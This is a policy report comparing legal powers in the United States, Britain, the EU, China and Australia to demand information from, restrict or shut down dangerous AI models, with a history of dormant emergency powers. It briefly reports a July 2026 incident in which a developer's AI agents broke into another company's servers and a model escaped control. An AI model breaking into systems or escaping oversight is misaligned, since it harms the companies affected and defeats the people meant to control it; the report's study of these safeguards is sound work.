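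A halt that frees scarce computing power has reasonable support in the text and in history, but courts would probably strike down an order to stop a model simply because it is dangerous. No court has ruled on either.

The government might not need to win in court to get what it needs from a Title I order. According to Rozenshtein, a company would most likely comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order, and judges can sometimes act on such a request within days. Those days of compliance might be enough for a brief emergency. Baker observes that a potential power can also give officials enough leverage to get what they want through consultation, without invoking it. Temporary compliance and this leverage would help officials in a real crisis, but they would equally help officials who wanted to coerce a company on a weak legal pretext.

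### National emergencies and foreign threats

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can activate powers in other statutes by declaring a national emergency, but must specify which of those powers the government will use. The Act does not define an emergency, so a president could declare one over AI. The declaration would not authorise anyone to stop a model unless one of the other statutes did.

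The most important of these powers comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets the president block or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and require records of those dealings. Presidents mainly use it for sanctions. They can use it only against an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States.

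A foreign government that stole an American model and used it in attacks would meet this test, and so would a foreign company whose own model was causing the harm. The July 2026 attack would not, because an American developer's agents broke into another American company. Large AI companies have foreign investors and customers, so lawyers could easily find a foreign interest in the property, but this doesn't make the threat foreign.

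Even against a foreign threat, the president cannot use the Act to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on these exceptions when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A chatbot's answers and openly published model weights might fall under the same exceptions, but no court has decided this.

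In 2024, Bullock and colleagues counted the Act among the powers already being applied to AI. Executive Order 14110 had invoked it in a plan to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

The restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were based on export controls, which are not an emergency power. These controls require licences for some exports of software and data. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so strict controls can disrupt a developer's workforce. Export controls do not give officials a general power to make a developer stop running a model in the United States for American users.

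### Network shutdowns under section 706

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (section 606 in the US Code) is the closest thing in federal law to an internet kill switch. It treats wireless and wired communications differently.

After proclaiming a national emergency, the president can exercise power over radio stations and certain devices that emit radio waves. Bullock and colleagues note that "devices" might include computers and servers, though they think officials are unlikely to use the power this way. That reading is hard to support because the statute covers only devices "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added this language in 1951, when it worried about enemy aircraft homing in on American transmitters.

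Data centres mostly depend on fibre-optic cable, which falls under the rules for wired communications. Under those rules, the president must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States before the government can close or take control of any "facility or station for wire communication". An AI attack by a hostile state might justify such a proclamation, but an accident at an American laboratory would not.

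The power is also hard to target narrowly because it applies to communications facilities. An order would most naturally go to a network operator and could disconnect everyone who depends on the same facility. No president has used the power to shut down the internet, and no court has decided how far it reaches. An official who wanted to isolate a data centre by cutting its electricity would have to use separate laws on the power grid.

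### Disaster relief and government purchasing

The Stafford Act of 1988, which governs federal disaster relief, defines an emergency as any occasion on which the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe. That definition is broad enough to include a blackout caused by an AI system. A governor usually has to request an emergency declaration, although the president can act alone when the federal government has the main responsibility. More generous aid is available after a "major disaster", but the Act limits that term to natural catastrophes, fires, floods and explosions, so a purely digital attack would not qualify.

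A declaration releases money and lets the president direct federal agencies to help, but it gives no authority over an AI developer. The Act would therefore help restore electricity and supply hospitals while officials used some other law to deal with the model.

Government purchasing laws let agencies designate a supplier a supply-chain risk and exclude it if an adversary could use its products to spy on or sabotage government systems. The Defense Department designated Anthropic in 2026 during a dispute with the company, and Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that Anthropic would keep supplying the military for a six-month transition period. A designation can remove a model from government systems over time, but it doesn't stop private customers from using the model or the developer from running it.

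The Commerce Department has a stronger tool against foreign suppliers. Under rules based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, it can prohibit Americans from dealing in technology linked to foreign adversaries, as it did with the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. It could ban a Chinese AI service in the same way.

Center for American Progress' *The White House* describes how presidents have attached conditions to federal contracts on matters such as paid sick leave. A president could also try to use contracts to require AI suppliers to report incidents or maintain a shutdown procedure. These requirements would have to be in place before the emergency, and courts could block them, as they blocked a vaccination requirement for contractors under President Biden.

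### Asking a court to stop a model

If a developer refused to act, the attorney general could ask a federal judge for an injunction. In an urgent case, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the developer, initially for up to 14 days. But the government needs a legal ground for either order, and federal law contains no general ban on running a dangerous model.

The closest precedent is from 2011, when the Justice Department went to court over Coreflood, a network of infected computers that thieves used to steal banking credentials. The department relied on laws that let the attorney general seek injunctions against fraud and illegal interception. The judge allowed the government to replace the thieves' servers with its own and send the infected machines a command to stop the program. A court can therefore authorise the government to stop software remotely on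 other people's computers. However, a frontier AI developer would contest such an order, while the Coreflood defendants were unidentified criminals who did not appear in court to object.

The July attack shows how hard it may be to find legal grounds for an injunction. Breaking into another company's servers would ordinarily violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets victims, including government bodies, sue for one. But the law generally requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July. A developer that kept its agents running after discovering such a connection would be in a much weaker legal position.

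The attorney general can sometimes sue without a statute that specifically authorises it. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a railway strike because the government had a duty to keep interstate commerce and the mail moving. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and several justices stressed that Congress had not authorised such an injunction. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but in that case it could cite the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts the disclosure of nuclear weapons data. Bullock and colleagues list that Act among the laws that might reach AI, but it would help only if a model could reveal such data.

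Courts have also resisted letting the government use a general procedural law to command technology companies. Rozenshtein recalls that the FBI tried to use the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers, to make Apple unlock iPhones. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. A developer resisting a shutdown could cite that ruling and add that Congress has not passed the AI Kill Switch Act, which has been before it since July 2026.

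## Powers and plans in Britain, the European Union, China and Australia

British ministers, unlike American officials, could already use a general emergency law to order a company to switch off a dangerous model. The European Union has no equivalent, but it can remove a model from its market much as it would an unsafe product. China and Australia start from disaster plans that cover every kind of hazard, and they rely on other laws to compel companies to act.

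The table shows what the main laws would let each government do, as of early December 2026. As with the United States, these readings are based on the text of the laws, not on court rulings about AI.

| Law | Obtain information | Secure computing power | Restrict or stop a model | Cut network access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Civil Contingencies Act | In a grave emergency | In a grave emergency | In a grave emergency, within Britain | In a grave emergency |
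| Britain: Communications Act, section 132 | No | No | No | For public safety or national security |
| EU: AI Act | Yes | No | On the EU market | No |
| EU: Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | After activation | After activation | No | No |
| China: emergency, cybersecurity and AI rules | Yes | In an emergency | Services open to the public | In specific areas |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | If critical infrastructure is at risk | No | Arguable | If critical infrastructure is at risk |

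### Britain's general emergency law

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do. They could require a developer to hand over its records, requisition a data centre or ban anyone in Britain from running a named model. The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them without the monarch if arranging for the monarch to do so would cause serious delay.

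The Act sets three conditions:

- **Emergency:** an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
- **Necessity:** the regulations are needed to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it. Ministers may duplicate an existing law only if relying on that law would risk serious delay or might not work well enough.
- **Urgency:** the need is urgent.

The regulations must also be proportionate and compatible with human rights law, and they cannot impose prison terms longer than three months. They lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament if either House has not approved them by then.

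The main difficulty in applying the Act to AI is its definition of "emergency". The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries and the disruption of energy, money, communications or health services. An AI agent that was disabling hospital computers would clearly qualify, but one that had escaped onto the internet and harmed nobody would qualify only if ministers could show that serious damage was coming. The security test is narrow, because a foreign state could steal a model's weights without committing an act of war or terrorism.

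If an attack like the one on Hugging Face had hit a London company, it would almost certainly not have met the test, because the main loss was some private source code.

Ministers have one narrower power that doesn't require an emergency of this kind. Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets them direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a network or communications service to protect public safety or national security. They could use it to disconnect a data centre through its network provider but, as in America, this could cut off everyone else who uses that provider.

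### The gap the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". According to Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, it also called the existing safeguards "imperfect and fragile" because they rely heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. It wanted an AI bill to give the government emergency powers to:

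- obtain information from AI companies;
- direct what the companies do;
- restrict access to models, if necessary.

It also wanted companies to report serious incidents and take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.

Taken literally, the finding is hard to reconcile with the Civil Contingencies Act, which could supply all three powers in a catastrophe. The finding is much stronger for the period before a catastrophe. An official who suspects that a model is copying itself needs the developer's records to find out whether there is an emergency, but the Act provides no way to demand those records until ministers can show that an emergency exists or is imminent. Unless officials have drafted regulations in advance, they would also have to write them during the crisis.

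Events in 2026 support the think tank's view of voluntary commitments. In October the minister for AI, Narayan, told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with developers and the US government to keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, tests those models. By then it was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but its access still depended on others' agreement.

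### What became of the search for British powers

The promised AI bill has not appeared, and the debate has moved to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to update the rules on protecting essential services from cyber attack. That bill is not yet law. The Commons considered Lords amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

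The bill as introduced would let ministers direct regulated companies to act, or stop acting, when a threat to their computer systems endangers national security. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulated companies include data centre operators, many cloud providers and firms that manage other organisations' IT. Ministers could therefore tell a British data centre to isolate a system, but they could direct an AI developer only if it belonged to one of the regulated groups. One speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) saw little point in such extensive powers if the government stayed "wilfully blind" to the greatest threats.

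Howse reported on 4 September 2026 that ministers were looking into a power to limit who can use an AI system if it seriously threatens national security (*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). Around the same time, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed amending the bill to let ministers shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. He called the powers a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). The MP Alex Sobel had sought "last-resort" powers through *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026).

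The government's announcements were more cautious. In *Artificial intelligence update* on 7 September, Narayan (2026) described the summer's incidents, one of which involved the AI Security Institute's own agents, and said existing good security practice would almost certainly have prevented them. On 12 October he said ministers were considering how to have near misses reported and AI incidents properly investigated. He did not mention a power to restrict a model in either statement, but in a speech also given on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

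A week later the government tabled an AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations and a consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it went much further and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer could count as a "critical supplier" under the bill if an energy company or data centre used its model.

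That would stretch the category a long way. The government's original examples of critical suppliers were firms that provide diagnostics to the National Health Service or chemicals to water companies, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Stretching the category could also matter more than the inspections, because a developer that became a regulated company might then be subject to national security directions from ministers. Britain could then have something close to a power to restrict models without Parliament ever voting on a kill switch. But three months after Howse's report, ministers had openly proposed only a power to investigate and test models, not to restrict them.

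Smith objects that Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own and needs quick access to American and Chinese models, partly to find flaws in its own software. She cites research that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed emergency powers but told ITPro that they solve only half the problem, because foreign suppliers can already switch off services that Britain depends on. This dependence also weakens the powers, because a British order could block a model for users in Britain while the model kept running in Texas.

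British response plans are at an early stage too. The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a team for incidents involving AI agents. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are helping to write plans for agents that cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the incidents that governments are set up to handle. If one happened now, officials would have to adapt their arrangements for cyber attacks.

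### The European Union: recalling a model

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a product that a company places on the European market. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has it. Those duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

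The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can now go through the following steps:

1. **Demand documents.** It can require a developer to supply information about a model. A false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine.
2. **Test the model.** If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this by sending the Commission a formal alert.
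3. **Require a remedy.** It can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that testing has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls the third step a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must have evaluated a model before it can ask the developer to reduce its risks. The Act doesn't require an evaluation before a restriction or recall, so the Commission could argue that it may go straight to either measure in a crisis. It would normally have to give the developer at least ten working days to respond first, but it can skip this in urgent cases.

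Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to infrastructure, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to fifteen days for most cases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that companies that decline to sign the code must show by other means that they comply with the Act. They add that, under the code, developers should estimate when they might build models more dangerous than any that exist, which would give officials some warning.

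The Commission could have a model withdrawn from European customers, but it couldn't stop the developer from running it in another country, and it could do little about weights that people had already downloaded. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so OpenAI's unreleased research model from the July 2026 attack would probably have been beyond the Commission's strongest powers.

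In a crisis, EU governments would turn to the cyber blueprint, a recommendation they adopted in June 2025. It sets out how national technical teams, the heads of national cyber agencies and political leaders should share information and work together during a large cyber attack. It creates no new powers over companies. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, so an order to seize servers or cut a cable would have to come from a national government under its own law.

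The EU's closest equivalent to a standby emergency power is the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since 29 May 2026. In normal times it requires little more than planning and training. If a crisis threatens trade within the EU, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can activate a "vigilance mode" and then an "emergency mode", each for up to six months at a time. In emergency mode, the Commission can ask companies to report their stocks and capacity and to give priority to certain orders.

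European legislators wrote the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act to keep goods, services and workers moving, after governments closed borders and hoarded masks in the COVID-19 pandemic. The act might help the Commission find spare cloud capacity for hospitals after an AI attack, but it provides no means of stopping an AI model. It also excludes semiconductors, which have their own law.

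### China: a plan that names AI

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security. Two months later President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China should build systems for early warning of AI risks and emergency response. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, which the researchers define as events causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

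Chinese officials handle all emergencies in four phases, which come from the Emergency Response Law. In December 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted a guide that applies them to companies offering generative AI, and it issued the final version in September 2025:

| Phase | What the guide asks of an AI company |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in readiness before anything goes wrong |
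| Monitoring and early warning | Watch the model's inputs and outputs continuously, preferably with automated tools |
| Response and rescue | Act quickly on emergencies it has identified |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess its own response afterwards |

The guide sorts incidents into ten categories taken from a national standard on cybersecurity incidents. They cover threats such as AI-generated cyber attacks, model tampering and hidden backdoors. The guide also ranks incidents on the four-level severity scale that China uses for other emergencies. The levels are usually translated as especially serious, serious, relatively serious and ordinary. The cybersecurity standard sets the level by the importance of the system affected, the losses to the organisation and the harm to society. A shared scale lets a company and a ministry agree quickly on how far up to escalate an incident. It suits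 a data breach better than a model that has escaped control, because the damage from such a model may be invisible at first.

The guide is advice, but Chinese officials also have strong legal powers. Under the generative AI rules of 2023, companies must register models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. Regulators can suspend the service of a company that seriously breaches the rules. The Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a specific area during a major public security incident, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. This power is broader than the American power over wired networks. The Emergency Response Law lets governments requisition equipment and premises.

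China's powers grew out of its control of information. To pass the assessment, a company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues find that the rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They consider China's preparations for an AI catastrophe underdeveloped, and want regulators to require tests for dangerous capabilities and have companies commit in advance to specific safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary version of such a system in July 2025, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can halt a model's development or release.

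The 2023 rules also do not cover organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public. If a research model escaped during testing, China would therefore face roughly the same legal gap as the EU, although its wider security laws give officials more ways to act despite it.

### Australia: the case for naming AI

Australia manages emergencies through its Crisis Management Framework, which assigns a lead minister and a national plan to each type of hazard. The National Coordination Mechanism brings together the agencies and companies involved. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government said it would handle AI incidents under this framework and was assessing how they fit into it.

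Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that AI incidents do not fit the existing categories. Without a category of their own, they would probably be handled by the cyber security minister under the cyber response plan. The framework defines a cyber incident as one that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. But if a chatbot coaches someone through making a biological weapon, every computer involved is working normally, and a cyber response would put the wrong agency in charge and bring in the wrong experts.

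Grundy and Sadler want the framework to name AI as a hazard. This would take little effort and give officials no new powers. They also want a separate plan that settles who can authorise each response, from restricting access to a model to isolating the systems it runs on, and they want AI developers and data centre operators to meet the emergency managers before a crisis. China's national plan names AI security in a list, and the detailed guidance is addressed to companies, so Grundy and Sadler overstate China's preparations when they present it as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis.

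Australia's strongest legal power is in the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. When an incident seriously threatens critical infrastructure and no other law offers an effective response, a minister can authorise officials to demand information from a company or order it to act. Officials can order a company to act only if it is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself. In a cyber attack, as a last resort, the government can send in its signals intelligence agency to change or disconnect the company's computers. The prime minister and the defence minister must agree first.

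Officials could probably use these powers to order a commercial data centre to cut off an agent that was attacking the power grid. It is much less clear whether they could give the same order to a company that only develops or runs a model, because the Act does not treat frontier AI as a separate source of risk. Grundy and Sadler want the government to review the Act so that it clearly covers major providers of AI computing power. Even then, an order under the Act would do little about a model running overseas.

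### How the approaches compare

General emergency law grants the broadest powers but applies late. A British minister could do more to a data centre than the European Commission could, but only once serious damage was occurring or imminent. Product regulation applies much earlier, and the Commission can question a developer before anyone is hurt. But because it regulates products, it can miss a model that the developer keeps in its own laboratory. Unlike either kind of law, an all-hazards plan establishes who is in charge on the first day, but officials still need a statute if a company refuses to cooperate.

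The approaches therefore work better together than as alternatives, and each of the four governments lacks a different part. Britain has the emergency law but is still writing the plan. The EU has the early powers but must leave the use of force to its member states. Australia has a framework and strong powers over infrastructure but has not yet connected either to AI developers. China has most of the parts but the fewest independent checks on how officials use them.

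A model escape like the one in July 2026 would probably fall below Britain's threshold for an emergency, outside the EU's and China's rules on AI products, and outside Australia's definition of critical infrastructure. Police in all four jurisdictions could investigate it as a computer crime, but officials who wanted to stop the model that day would have to ask the developer to do it.

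## How dormant emergency powers have been used in practice

A government that can only ask a developer to stop a dangerous model could enact a dormant power to order the stop. This is a safe hedge only if officials don't use the power until the kind of crisis legislators had in mind occurs, and the history of older powers gives some idea of how likely they are to wait.

### Nixon's price freeze

In August 1970 Congress passed the Economic Stabilization Act, which let the president freeze prices, rents, wages and salaries. The Act did not require an emergency, or any finding of fact, before a freeze. President Nixon opposed such controls and said he did not intend to use them. The Democrats who controlled Congress had little reason to think he would, and they could blame him for inflation if he did nothing.

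On 15 August 1971, a year after signing the Economic Stabilization Act, Nixon froze prices and wages for 90 days. Foreign governments wanted to exchange their dollars for gold, which had created a real currency crisis, but inflation was about 4.5% and had been falling. A federal court upheld the Act within ten weeks of the freeze. Controls continued in various forms until April 1974, and inflation passed 12% later that year, partly because of oil and food shortages.

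The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 authorised exactly what Nixon did when he froze wages and prices in August 1971. Congress had relied on his reluctance to use the power, but he was free to change his mind. The Act was originally due to expire in February 1971, but Congress kept extending it.

### Emergency tariffs

Nixon imposed a 10% surcharge on imports on the same day. In 1975 an appeals court upheld the surcharge under an older emergency law that let the president "regulate" importation. In 1977 Congress replaced the peacetime part of that law with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress meant the new law to be narrower but kept the word "regulate". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson concluded from the committee reports that Congress had intended to grant a power to freeze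 and control foreign property.

For 48 years no president used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to impose tariffs. In February 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illicit drugs and announced tariffs under the Act on Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another emergency over the trade deficit and extended tariffs to almost every trading partner. Rates reached 145% on some Chinese goods.

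Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their rulings during the appeals, so importers kept paying. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough. The ruling therefore gives an AI developer less help against an ambiguous order than its result might suggest.

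By then the government had collected more than $130 billion in tariffs, and within hours it imposed replacements under a different law, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that campaigned against the tariffs, estimates that they cost each American household $1,000 in 2025.

### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's Parliament took much more care over its Emergencies Act of 1988. It replaced the War Measures Act, which Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had used in 1970 to detain hundreds of people after kidnappings by Quebec separatists. Under the Emergencies Act, ministers can declare a national emergency only if no other law can deal with the situation. A "public order emergency" also requires a threat to Canada's security, as the intelligence service's statute defines it. Parliament must vote on the declaration,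 and a public inquiry must follow.

No government used Canada's Emergencies Act for 34 years. Justin Trudeau's government invoked it on 14 February 2022 against protesters who opposed COVID-19 rules and had occupied central Ottawa with trucks and blocked border crossings. Police cleared the capital, and banks froze about 280 accounts without a court order. The government ended the emergency after nine days.

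The inquiry concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that ministers had met the Act's threshold. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024. It found that there was no national emergency within the meaning of the Act and that some of the measures violated protections for free expression and against unreasonable searches. Police had reopened the busiest border bridge under ordinary law the day before the declaration. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in January 2026.

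The Act's safeguards may explain why the emergency was so short, but they did not stop ministers from acting when, in the courts' view, the conditions for doing so did not exist.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most relevant case involves the AI developer Anthropic, whose contracts prohibited the Pentagon from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company allow all lawful uses by the end of that week. Officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to obtain the software anyway, according to people cited in Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude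 is too dangerous for the military to use and the second implies that the military must have it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Congress did not intend the Defense Production Act to give officials "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The Pentagon did not invoke the Act, so a count of invocations would miss this episode.

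Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally found that its products posed a supply-chain risk. The department relied on an older procurement statute, section 3252, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which Congress passed in 2018 amid fears about foreign suppliers such as Kaspersky. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court and got opposite results.

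A judge in California blocked the section 3252 designation in late March and permanently set it aside on 27 August. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that the judge ruled the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* adds that the judge found the administration had retaliated for public criticism and found no credible threat.

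On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the opinion at length. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains a new version. It also excused the Pentagon for giving no advance notice, because Anthropic had been able to object afterwards. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views.

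Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant only deliberate subversion, because the same list in the statute includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

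The timing of the courts' decisions matters as much as their content:

| Measure | How long it applied | Courts' decision | Time to that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US price freeze, 1971 | 90 days, then other controls until 1974 | Lawful | 10 weeks |
| US emergency tariffs, 2025 | About a year | Unlawful | About a year |
| Canada's emergency, 2022 | 9 days | Unlawful | 23 months, and almost 4 years to the appeal ruling |
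| Anthropic designation, section 3252 | About 3 weeks before a judge blocked it | Unlawful | Almost 6 months |
| Anthropic designation, 2018 law | Still in force | Lawful, rehearing requested | Almost 7 months |

A court stopped an unlawful measure early only in the California case. The government's opponents also gained less from winning because its powers overlapped. The administration switched to another trade law after losing on tariffs, and it still had the 2018 designation after losing in California.

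### How many powers exist and how long emergencies last

These famous cases leave out the powers that have stayed dormant. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, has tried to count them all. Its catalogue listed 136 powers that become available in a national emergency, 123 when the president declares one and 13 when Congress does. Goitein, who directs the center's work on national security, gives a total of 137 by 2025 in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025). The president can activate 96 of the original 136 by signing a declaration, with no further condition.

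The Brennan Center reports that 67% of emergency powers appear never to have been invoked, but its wording leaves unclear whether that means 67% of all 136 powers (about 91) or of only the 58 that are more than 50 years old (about 39). Six powers have each been used more than ten times, and presidents often invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act several times a year.

Dozens of emergency powers have stayed dormant for decades. This supports the argument for keeping standby powers as a hedge, but less than it seems to, because a power that nobody has used has never helped in a crisis.

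Declared emergencies often outlast the events that prompted them. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. President Carter declared the oldest emergency still in effect in November 1979, over the hostage crisis in Iran, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later. Most of the long-lived emergencies support sanctions, which Congress has largely accepted as a routine tool of foreign policy, so their length is weak evidence of abuse. Others have been shorter, such as the COVID-19 emergency, which lasted about three years and ended when President Biden signed a resolution passed by Congress.

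Goitein found surprisingly little abuse before 2019. Apart from emergencies used to impose sanctions, presidents had declared only five under the Act, all after sudden events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2019, Trump declared one to build a border wall that Congress had refused to fund, and remarked, "I didn't need to do this." Congress voted to end that emergency, but he vetoed the resolution. Biden later tried to cancel student debt under an emergency law, but the Supreme Court blocked the plan. In the first eight months of his second term, Trump declared nine national emergencies.

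A legislator who studied the record in 2018 would have seen 42 years of restraint, which was too little evidence to put the risk of misuse near zero. Even if the chance of misuse were the same every year, 42 years without misuse would rule out only rates above about 7% a year, at the usual 95% confidence. The chance also varies, because it depends on who holds office and on what their predecessors got away with.

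### What comparisons between countries show

*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) compared periods with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), raised the figure to 75%. Lührmann and Rooney have also warned that Trump's 2019 emergency declaration placed the United States among eroding democracies.

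These are relative figures. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year (an invented number), a 59% increase would raise it to about 3.2%. The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis, as the change from 59% to 75% shows.

Selection effects are a bigger problem. Governments declare emergencies during wars, revolts and economic collapses, which can damage a democracy even without a declaration. Leaders who already plan to weaken the courts or parliament are also more likely to declare one. Both patterns would produce a correlation between emergencies and democratic decline even if emergency powers did no harm. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this by comparing states of emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse. Statistical controls can remove some of the bias but not all of it, because no data set records leaders'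 intentions.

The study also compares declared emergencies with ordinary times, but a legislature deciding on a standby authority needs to compare having a dormant power with having none. That comparison is almost impossible to make across countries because about 90% of constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. The paper describes 351 past and present constitutions using 31 variables and an index of the powers they give to governments.

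Their data show that dormant powers rarely disappear. Only 17 countries have ever dropped emergency provisions from their constitutions, and all except Austria later brought them back. The grounds for using the provisions have also widened, with the share of emergency constitutions that name disasters rising from 7% in 1950 to 38% in 2017. Some checks grew over the same period. The share requiring someone other than the declarer to approve a declaration rose from 44% to 56%. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014, so unused powers are not the norm in constitutions, although they are in the Brennan Center's catalogue.

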